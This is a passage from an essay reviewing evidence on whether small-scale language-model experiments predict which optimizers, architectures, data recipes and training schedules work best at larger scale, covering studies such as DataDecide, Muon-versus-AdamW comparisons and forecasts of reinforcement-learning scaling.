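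μP doesn't guarantee that small models will reveal the right settings, though. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, point out that in theory the best learning rate settles down as models get wider, but this may happen too slowly to be useful. In one artificial task, the best learning rate for smaller networks became clearly wrong above a width of 8,192. They suggest that language models usually avoid this because a few directions of change produce most of the improvement and behave alike at every width. Extra width mainly helps with the rest, which has little effect on the best learning rate.

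### Tests in larger models

The forecast that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters is weak evidence, because it relied on a separate scaling law for each optimizer. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, fitted such laws to models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that leaving out a single run could greatly change the fitted constants. When they instead used the same exponents for every optimizer and gave each one an efficiency multiplier, the error in forecasts for their largest models fell by more than half. By this measure, a token of training text was worth 1.41 times as much with Muon as with AdamW in one family of models, and 2.08 times as much in another family trained on different text. But this law uses the same multiplier at every model size, so it can't show whether Muon's advantage shrinks as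 models grow.

Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, ran much larger tests at the chip company NVIDIA. Two of their models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One used 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters and trained on 3 trillion tokens, and the other used 8 billion of 72 billion and trained on 1 trillion. Each run took roughly 40 times as much compute as the largest in Wen's 2025 benchmark. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW in both models, but its benchmark results were less consistent:

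| Benchmark | 30 billion, AdamW | 30 billion, Muon | 72 billion, AdamW | 72 billion, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Coding, average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Maths, average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense, average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

In the larger model, Muon used batches twice as big as AdamW's, which lets a developer spread each step over more chips. Muon kept working well with very large batches, while AdamW got worse. A small test with small batches would miss this advantage. These results are good evidence that Muon still reaches a lower loss than AdamW at this scale, but Khona and colleagues don't report a compute-equivalent gain, so it isn't clear whether that gain is closer to 1.1 or 1.4. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has also trained a trillion-parameter model with a variant of Muon, which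 shows that the method works at that size but not how much compute it saves.

The NVIDIA team also found a fault in SOAP that is easy to overlook in small models. To save time, the standard version of SOAP updates part of its calculation only about every ten steps, using slightly outdated gradients. In a model with 621 million parameters, this made the loss oscillate early in training and then settle, but it ruined the run in a model with 8 billion parameters. Once the team updated that part at every step with current gradients, SOAP did about as well as Muon.

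### Faster by which measure?

Researchers mostly measure these gains in training text or the model's own arithmetic, which leaves out the optimizer's running time. Good implementations of matrix-based optimizers can keep the extra time per step below 10%, but others are slower. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a comparison on small models, calculations for the standard version of Muon took over half of the training time, and AdamW trained language models in less time. Muon's performance also dropped more than AdamW's when the researchers picked settings at random, so Muon may be a worse choice for a team that can't do much tuning.

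The extra time per step can matter in larger models too. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports tests on image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. After the same number of steps, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW at all four sizes. But each Muon step took longer, which cancelled some or all of the advantage in training time.

A lower pretraining loss may not lead to a better model after fine-tuning, either. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained nearly 600 models with 30 to 600 million parameters and fine-tuned them on material such as maths questions and music. Fine-tuning lowers a model's loss on the new material but usually raises it on ordinary text, because the model forgets some of what it learned. The researchers tried many learning rates for each model and compared the best trade-offs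 between learning and forgetting.

Muon had lower pretraining loss than AdamW throughout. It also gave the better trade-off after fine-tuning when models were pretrained on little text, but AdamW did better with enough text. For one set of maths questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest models and at only 10 in the largest. Developers usually train on 20 or more, so with the usual amount of text, Muon would have done better in small models and AdamW in the largest. The researchers haven't tested models with billions of parameters, where the trend may not continue.

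### Changes to the architecture

Researchers had similar doubts about changes to a model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside it. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer architecture, and researchers have proposed many modifications to it. In 2021, Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 of them on models with about 220 million parameters, using the same code and training recipe for each. Most of the reported gains disappeared or were no larger than the differences between seeds. These models weren't unusually large, so the gains probably failed to replicate for reasons other than size. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay et al., 2022) compared ten architectures at different sizes and found that the best one could change as models grew.

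*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeats Narang's experiment with 20 newer modifications in models with 1.2 billion parameters, and tests ten of them again at 3 billion. Most again brought little or no benefit. A developer who reads about a new modification should therefore expect little or no benefit from it, even before considering whether any benefit would persist in a larger model.

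### Methods that gain more in larger models

Small tests can also make a developer reject a good method. Suppose the reducible loss falls as a/C^α with the old method and as b/C^β with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives a compute-equivalent gain of

f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β),

where k is a constant and C is the old method's compute. If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If α is 0.08 and β is 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.2, so a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies it by about four. A method that needs twice as much compute as its rival in a small test would need only half as much in a run a thousand times larger.

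Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that such methods produced most of the past decade's progress. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues had estimated that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The team also measured the gain from switching to the Transformer from an older architecture called the LSTM. Multiplying all the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured gain from all the changes together was only 7.9-fold. Some of the improvements evidently overlap, so a team that combines the results of separate small tests will overestimate the total gain.

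The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 levels of compute gives an estimated 352-fold efficiency gain from switching to an early Transformer recipe. Following Hoffmann's advice on model size instead of Kaplan's multiplies that gain by an estimated 3.7, and this benefit also grows with scale. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the estimated 3,360-fold total gain, measured in logarithms because gains multiply.

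The 88% figure relies on a very long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Better tuning of the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. But the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team raised or lowered the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25%. The growth from 7.9 to 29 is stronger evidence because it didn't require extrapolation to larger models.

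Gains that grow with compute also make it harder to measure progress against a fixed older method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that mixture-of-experts models seem to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but only because developers train them with more compute. Compared with ordinary Transformers, their gain stays at about twofold, with no yearly progress.

Most of the smaller improvements the team tested showed no sign of growing with scale, and neither did Adam's advantage over an older optimizer, SGD. But some newer optimizers may behave differently. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the gain from an optimizer called ADANA rose with compute to about 1.4, while Muon's gain fell. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports a similar difference as training gets longer.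 AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as much text as Muon across most training lengths. ADANA started behind Muon but eventually caught up, so short runs alone would have made ADANA look like the worse choice.

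## Do small models pick the right training data for large ones?

Developers also use small models to choose training data, as the K2 Team did with its mixtures. They usually train only the winner at full size, so they never learn how the rejected options would have done. For *DataDecide*, however, Magnusson and colleagues trained every candidate at their largest size, including those that had done badly in small models. It is the closest thing in AI to a study of fund persistence that includes failed funds.

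### How DataDecide works

Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 data recipes, each a collection of text with rules for filtering and mixing it. Some were well-known public collections, such as C4 and Dolma. Others were variants, such as Dolma without program code, or the tenth of a web collection that an automatic filter rated highest. For each recipe, the team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size. That made 1,050 models, although the team stopped some of the smaller repeat runs early. The project took about 820,000 hours of chip time, three times as much as the main run for Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter model.

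The team judged which recipes were better by the 1-billion-parameter models' average accuracy across ten multiple-choice benchmarks and three seeds. It then measured the smaller models' decision accuracy, the share of the 300 recipe pairs that their results ranked in the same order. Guessing would get about half right.

Models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better recipe for a 1-billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairs, or 240 of 300. Each small model took about 2% of the compute of a large one, so testing all 25 recipes took about half the compute of one large run.

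We can convert decision accuracy into a rank correlation called Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Here it is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, where chance would give 0. (Spearman's correlation, which the fund studies used, is usually higher for the same data. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a τ of 0.6 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.8.)

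This is much stronger persistence than most fund studies find. Random rankings of 25 unrelated recipes would typically fall within about 7 percentage points of 50%, so luck is very unlikely to explain 80%. But most of the recipes are versions or mixtures of a few collections, so they provide less evidence than 25 unrelated ones would, much like funds that hold similar shares.

### What the wrong choices cost

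Decision accuracy counts every pair equally, but a developer mainly cares about finding the best recipe. Viola (2026) calculated in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* that if a small model ranked the worst of the 25 recipes first and put all the others in the right order, it would get only 24 pairs wrong. Its decision accuracy would be 92%, higher than any of the smaller sizes in DataDecide achieved, yet the developer would choose the worst recipe.

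The real small models did much better than that worst case. But when Viola checked how much accuracy a developer would lose by using the recipe that scored highest at each of the 13 smaller sizes, the loss was still more than one point at all but four sizes, compared with a gap of 7.6 points between the best and worst recipes. Luck also tends to explain part of the top recipe's lead in a small test. A developer with enough compute should therefore retest the top few recipes in a larger model.

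### Do scaling laws choose better?

Ranking recipes at one model size can't show whether one that starts behind will catch up at larger sizes. Scaling laws could in principle, so Magnusson and colleagues fitted them to results from several sizes for each recipe and chose the recipe with the highest forecast. None of the eight versions they tried led to better choices than ranking the recipes at one size with the same amount of compute.

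Forecasting errors may explain this. Even when the team fitted its standard version to every size below 1 billion parameters, forecasts for individual benchmarks were off by an average of 3.1 points, which is large compared with the differences between most recipes. Trends for different recipes often crossed, but the team found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

This is some reason to doubt the K2 Team's decision to trust a forecast over its measurements. However, the K2 Team was forecasting across a 7,000-fold increase in compute, whereas going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters in DataDecide increases compute about 50-fold. The order of the recipes has more room to change over the larger increase, so a simple ranking may be less reliable there.

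### Why some benchmarks are more predictable

Decision accuracy varied greatly between benchmarks. Small models could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about 100,000 times less compute than the large models used. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained versions of the large models did much better than guessing.

Magnusson and colleagues explain part of the variation by the noise between runs of the same recipe and the spread of scores between recipes. Suppose every recipe's true score is equally good relative to the others in small and large models, and we know the large models' true scores exactly. If the scores and the noise follow normal distributions with standard deviations s and σ, then

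expected decision accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arcsin(s/√(s² + σ²)).

Decision accuracy is 65% if the spread is half as large as the noise, 75% if they are equal, and 90% if the spread is three times as large. Noise alone could therefore produce a decision accuracy of 80%, even if the true ranking of recipes stayed the same as models grew.

Researchers can improve the ratio by changing how they score the answers. Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability that small models gave to the correct answer, which is a smoother score than whether they chose it. With this score, they predicted the 1-billion-parameter models' accuracy ranking with over 80% decision accuracy on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks, using 0.01% of the compute, roughly enough to train a 10-million-parameter model. As the small models approached the size of the large ones, ordinary accuracy predicted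 the ranking better, perhaps because it also depends on the probability a model gives to wrong answers.

Heineman and colleagues made a similar comparison using bits per byte, which is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes. They used the 150-million-parameter models to predict the ranking of the 1-billion-parameter ones. The signal-to-noise ratios are for the larger models.

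| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| Social IQa | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55% | 80% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
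| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |

The improvement on the two maths benchmarks, Minerva MATH and GSM8K, is less useful than it looks. Heineman and colleagues use the same score for small and large models when they calculate decision accuracy, so the last column measures how well small models predict which large model gives the correct answers a higher probability. Magnusson and colleagues found that this kind of score barely helped predict which large models would solve more maths problems.

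Other ways to reduce noise had smaller effects. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints of both small and large models raised decision accuracy on a 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, even though it left far fewer questions. Many of the noisy subjects had mistakes in their answer keys.

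### Why identical settings can misrank recipes

DataDecide used the same training settings for every recipe at each model size, but developers usually tune a large model's settings to suit its data. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a small test should therefore identify the recipe that will be best after tuning. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a filtered web collection, and on a version with more of the repeated text removed. DCLM gave better results at one common learning rate, but a slightly higher rate reversed the order.

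They explain the reversal by considering a single training step. If g is the gradient on the training text, h the gradient on the validation text, H the curvature of the validation loss and η the learning rate, the validation loss changes by approximately

−η h·g + (η²/2) gᵀHg.

The first term is larger when training on a recipe pushes the model in a direction that also helps on the validation text. The second measures how much the step overshoots, and it grows with the square of the learning rate.

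Suppose that at learning rate η, recipe A changes the loss by −10η + 5η² and recipe B by −8η + 3.5η² (these numbers are invented). At a learning rate of 0.1, A lowers the loss more, by 0.95 against 0.77. At 1.5, B is ahead, by 4.13 against 3.75. With each recipe at its own best learning rate, A is ahead again, by 5.00 against 4.57. A team would therefore choose the better recipe if it compared both at a very low rate, but not if it compared them at 1.5.

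Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The equation doesn't guarantee that this works. If B's second term were 3η², B would be better after tuning even though A would still be better at very low rates. The researchers prove that low rates preserve the order in a simple type of network if it is wide enough, but the main evidence for language models comes from their experiments.

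They tested 23 recipes, which differed in their sources, filtering and removal of repeated text, and tuned the large models separately for each one. This took over 20,000 training runs. With standard learning rates, the Spearman correlation between the rankings of small and large models was below 0.75. With low rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three types of small model they tried. Under the normal approximation, decision accuracy rose from at most 78% to at least 88%.

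These results are good evidence for using low learning rates to rank recipes, at least by loss. However, the first term in the equation mostly measures how closely the training text resembles the validation text. Ten of the 23 recipes were variants of the Pile, the collection that also supplied the validation text, which may have made them easier to rank. But the correlations also improved on most of the separate benchmarks. A low learning rate leaves the small model poorly trained, so its results are useful for predicting how recipes will rank but give little indication of how well a large model will perform.

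### How similarly do small and large models respond to data?

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten sets of text and compared their losses on six tests. On most tests, the losses of 57-million-parameter models correlated strongly with those of the largest models, which used 175 times more compute. The smallest models, which used 370 times less compute than the largest, still predicted the largest models' losses well on four tests, but did worse on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test reading and factual knowledge. Small models' losses could help predict those of large models even when the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing.

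Six of the ten training sets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia. These sources differ much more than two versions of the same web collection, so their ranking is easier to predict. When Khaddaj and colleagues used small models for the finer task of selecting individual training examples, the benefit began to shrink once the small model used a quarter of the large one's compute.

Very small models may also be unreliable for choosing the proportions of a data mixture. *Olmix* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between how models with 30 million and 1 billion parameters rank mixtures, but only 0.73 when the smaller models have 1 million parameters.

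### When the best data changes with scale

Some reversals have a systematic cause. A strict filter leaves better text but less of it, so a model that trains for long enough has to repeat it many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared unfiltered web text with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of it. The unfiltered text was the worst choice at low compute and the best at high compute, but only for models that were large enough and trained for long enough. With the smallest models, which had 15 million parameters, there was no sign that unfiltered text would ever overtake most of the filtered versions.

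A developer with plenty of text may never reach the point where unfiltered text becomes the better choice. For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake text selected by one common filter at about 10^30 training operations, around 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite. This figure is very uncertain because they extrapolated it from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. The reversal in their own experiments is stronger evidence, and it means that a small test should repeat its text about as often as the planned run will.

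The ideal mixture of training data can also change with model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) finds that larger models benefit from a higher share of knowledge-rich text and a lower share of maths and code.

### Larger models and safety data

DataDecide and the experiments by Wang's team both stop at about 1 billion parameters, far below the size of leading models. There is a little evidence from larger ones. *FLUX* (2026) reports that its new training collection beat DCLM, and that DCLM beat a third collection, FineWeb, at 530 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. FLUX's average lead over DCLM was also the same, 1.1 points, at the two smaller sizes, but the developers of one of them made the comparison, and it covers only these three collections. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a manually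 tuned one at 16 billion, so the choice was still useful at the larger size, though other mixtures might have been better. None of these studies ranks many recipes in models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

The rankings also measure capability, so they don't show whether small models can identify the safest training data. The closest evidence concerns removing dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed unwanted material from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and this filtering worked better on larger models. At the largest size, a filtered model needed about 7,000 times as much compute to match an unfiltered one on the unwanted subject.

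This result may not extend to data chosen to improve behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out text related to biological threats gave lasting protection, but reports that filtering out toxic or generally harmful text sometimes made models easier to attack after safety training. A developer who picked the recipe with the least harmful text could therefore get a less safe model. DataDecide's 80% does not measure how often a small model would reveal this mistake.

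## Does an early lead last through the rest of training?

A team can start training every candidate at the planned size, rather than comparing them in small models, and continue only with the leaders. Stopping the others early saves a lot of compute, but the team may drop a candidate that would have been best after a full run. Wen's team found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross during training. The learning rate is a common reason for this.

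### Why a slow start can win

In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied programs that choose a learning rate based on its effect over only the next few training steps. These programs chose rates that were much too low for a long run, a problem the researchers called short-horizon bias.

The bias arises because the loss is steep in some directions and gentle in others. Random differences between batches of data keep pushing the parameters back and forth in the steep directions, and a high learning rate makes these swings larger. But a high rate also moves the parameters faster in the gentle directions, where they have a long way to go. Lowering the rate shrinks the swings, which reduces the loss immediately, but it also slows progress in the gentle directions.

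Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gentle directions contribute 0.50 to the loss at the start. After 100 steps, a run with a high learning rate has cut this to 0.07, while a run with a low rate has cut it only to 0.41. But the swings add 0.50 to the high-rate run's loss and only 0.03 to the low-rate run's, so the low-rate run is ahead, with a total loss of 0.44 against 0.57. If the high-rate run now switches to the low rate, most of its swings die out within 20 steps and its loss falls to about 0.10, while the low-rate run is still at 0.42.

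Wu and colleagues simulated a problem of this kind with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. A schedule of learning rates chosen to minimise the final loss reached 4.25, while one chosen to minimise the loss after each single step reached 63.86. When they removed the noise, the step-by-step choice was as good as the other. They also trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. The schedule tuned for 100 steps did better at first, but after 20,000 steps its training loss was more than 1,000 times that of the schedule tuned for the full length. (The difference in how many digits the networks got wrong was much less dramatic.)

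### Dropping the weakest runs

Successive halving is a common way to decide which runs to stop. A team might train 27 candidates for one hour each, continue the best nine to three hours, the best three to nine hours, and the best one to 27 hours. This takes 81 hours, whereas training all 27 to the end would take 729. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, points out that the method works well only if early rankings are similar to final ones. The team also can't tell whether it dropped a candidate that would have finished first, because it never trains the dropped candidates to the end.

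In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) could check for such mistakes because they had complete results for every candidate. They ran successive halving on two groups of five machine-learning methods, using more training data in each round. Successive halving almost always chose the best or second-best method in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often in the group whose curves crossed frequently. The methods were mostly simple ones applied to tabular data, so the experiment shows that crossings cause bad choices but not how common crossings are in language models.

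A team can reduce the risk by choosing the run with the best predicted finish instead of the current leader. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found that the loss curves of small and large models have nearly the same shape once each is divided by its final loss. This requires the models to have the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter, and the same value of

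τ = B ÷ (η × λ × D),

where B is the batch size, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the number of training tokens. Roughly, τ is the share of the run over which the optimizer averages its updates. A large τ removes more noise by the end but slows early progress.

Researchers can use a small model's training run to estimate how much further a large model's loss will fall. Suppose 30% of the way through training, a small model's loss is 1.20 times its final value with setting P and 1.10 times with setting Q. If the large model's loss at that point is 3.00 with P and 2.86 with Q, then Q is ahead. But dividing those losses by the small model's ratios gives predicted final losses of 2.50 for P and 2.60 for Q, so P is predicted to finish ahead.

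Bergsma and colleagues used this method to choose the weight decay for models with 1.7 and 3.3 billion parameters. After 30% of training in the smaller model and 10% in the larger one, it found a setting almost as good as the best. Simply choosing the setting that was ahead at the time worked early on in the larger model but failed in the smaller one. When they compared batch sizes with τ held constant, the curves kept their order, so the early leader also finished first. Some crossings are therefore avoidable, at least among settings of the same optimizer.

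Similar predictions are possible for fine-tuning. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combined measurements from a short trial with a description of the training data to predict the results of over 1,300 fine-tuning runs. This worked better than extrapolating from the early results alone, but all the runs started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

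Reinforcement learning has fewer established rules for extrapolation than pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of chip time) looking for some. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and measured the share of attempts it got right on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They described its progress with the curve

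R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the score at the start and C is the compute spent so far. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steeply the score rises. (This B has nothing to do with batch size.)

In their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500, when scores behave less regularly. The curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the model's scores followed it closely up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000.

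These forecasts are less impressive than the size of the runs suggests. They extend the training by a factor of two or three, while the K2 Team's forecast covered a factor of 7,000. According to the fitted curve for the longest run, the model had already made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000, so there was little further gain to predict. The stronger evidence is that fitting a sigmoid gave roughly the right ceiling, while fitting a power law did not.

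Khatri and colleagues also found that some settings did better early in training but worse later. Increasing the batch size in their recipe, ScaleRL, from 768 to 2,048 answers slowed learning but raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. By the fitted curves, the model had made 79% of its eventual gain after 5,000 GPU-hours with the small batch, compared with 21% with the large one. The large batch would take the lead only after tens of thousands of GPU-hours. Allowing longer answers raised the ceiling by the same amount, but the model took about 11,300 GPU-hours to make half its eventual gain, up from about 2,500.

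Three runs of the same recipe gave ceiling estimates that varied by up to 0.015, so the team treated differences below about 0.02 as noise. The benefit of a change may depend on the rest of the recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version, but removing it from the finished recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling.

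The curve also can't predict a breakdown. The team's version of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek's R1 model, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. In such runs, the model often wrote answers that exceeded the length limit, and training usually deteriorated once 10% to 15% of answers were cut off. In ScaleRL's 8-billion-parameter runs, fewer than 5% were cut off for most of training. A team deciding which run to continue should therefore check the share of cut-off answers as well as the scores.

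### How two predictable curves can cross

As an invented example, suppose a team compares two recipes that both start at a score of 0.20. Recipe X has A = 0.50, B = 1.5 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours. Recipe Y has a higher ceiling but learns more slowly, with A = 0.61, B = 1 and C_mid = 2,500 GPU-hours. At 1,000 GPU-hours, X has made half of its total gain of 0.30, so its score is 0.35. Y's score is 0.20 + 0.41 ÷ (1 + 2.5), or about 0.32.

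| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 4,000 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8,000 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 16,000 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The curves cross at about 5,200 GPU-hours, so a team that stopped at 4,000 and compared the scores would choose X. Checking whether X's lead was growing wouldn't have helped at first, because the lead grew between 1,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours. The order reverses even though both recipes follow their formulas exactly and their scores are perfectly predictable.

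The team might foresee the reversal by fitting a curve to each recipe's first 4,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings differ by 0.11, far more than the 0.02 that Khatri and colleagues treat as noise. However, the 0.02 margin comes from longer runs, and estimates from the first 4,000 GPU-hours would be less certain. In *DataDecide*, forecasts of this kind led to no better choices than a simple ranking.

Some reversals follow a regular pattern that a team can learn from runs that use less compute. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied how many answers a model writes to each problem before the training program updates it. Scores rose quickly but levelled off early when the model wrote few answers per problem, and rose for longer when it wrote more. The best number of answers therefore increased with the compute budget, up to a maximum. This pattern held for three models with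 4 to 8 billion parameters, but the maximum depended on the model and the problems.

It isn't clear how widely such patterns hold. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing programs and predicted how well they would perform with up to 100 times more compute. But in one of the two games, the best model size didn't rise steadily with compute, and the researchers doubt that scaling laws exist for every reinforcement-learning task.

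### Does the best base model stay best after post-training?

A lead can also disappear when a team moves from pretraining to post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on example conversations. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2% worse on the ARC science questions. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did no better than one trained on half as many tokens.

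Springer and colleagues think that longer training makes a model's abilities easier to damage. To test this, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on different amounts of text, then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its loss. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. Up to a point, longer training still helped because it improved the base model more than it increased the damage. Past that point, the damage grew faster than the base model improved. Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate delayed that point, but the model learned less of the new material.

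Developers often train small models this long or longer. OLMo-1B was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, and Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter model on about 3,700. But the researchers didn't see the problem in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. It may appear in larger models only after much longer training.

*No Second Run* reports a more reassuring result for a mixture-of-experts model that has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. The team fine-tuned 23 checkpoints from its main run and compared their scores before and after. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion training tokens, the base model's average score barely changed, but the average after fine-tuning rose from 70.5 to 72.9. Developers who looked only at the base scores might have stopped training too soon.

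The checkpoints with the best base scores weren't always the best after fine-tuning. The Spearman correlation between base and fine-tuned rankings was 0.80 for 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 for 10 later ones. The later checkpoints' base scores differed by only 1.2 points, so noise could easily have changed their order. The team also fine-tuned each checkpoint with only one seed. Ranking the checkpoints by how long they had trained predicted their order after fine-tuning much better, with a correlation of 0.96 in both groups. For this model, more pretraining still improved results after fine-tuning, even when the base scores no longer showed a benefit.

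### Comparing models after equal fine-tuning

Base scores can also be misleading when the models come from different developers, because some have already trained on material similar to the test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to remove this advantage by fine-tuning each model on a benchmark's training questions before testing it on that benchmark. They did this separately for 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

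The researchers then checked how well the rankings on different benchmarks agreed. Without the extra fine-tuning, the average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, meaning they ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After fine-tuning, the average τ was 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. So part of the disagreement between ordinary rankings seems to come from how well each model's training had prepared it for a particular test.

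Among base models, loss on general text before fine-tuning also predicted benchmark performance afterwards. This is good evidence that large differences between base models survive fine-tuning. It is compatible with the results for OLMo-1B, because Zhang and colleagues compared models from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, while Springer and colleagues compared late checkpoints of a single model, which had much closer base scores. Fine-tuning on one benchmark at a time is much narrower than the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant, and these results don't show whether safety behaviour would survive.

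### Predicting the results of reinforcement learning

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which higher scores after fine-tuning did not reliably predict better results after reinforcement learning. Loss on unfamiliar examples was a better predictor, as was pass@k with a large k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one, so a model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts can still improve, even though its single-attempt score is close to zero.

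The survey also links poor results from overtrained checkpoints to a lack of variety in their answers. A team could therefore measure variety before choosing a checkpoint. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

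It is harder to predict which problems a model will learn to solve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared several signals from two base models with the improvement on each problem after reinforcement learning. The best signal had a correlation of only 0.28 with the improvement for one base model and 0.16 for the other. The improvement of another model already post-trained from the same base was a somewhat better predictor, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.28. For these figures, the paper measured each model's improvement against a separate sample of the base model's answers, because errors in a shared sample would make the improvements look more alike than they are. A team post-training a new base model for the first time has no already post-trained model to use as a predictor.

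## Do safety properties seen in small models hold in larger ones?

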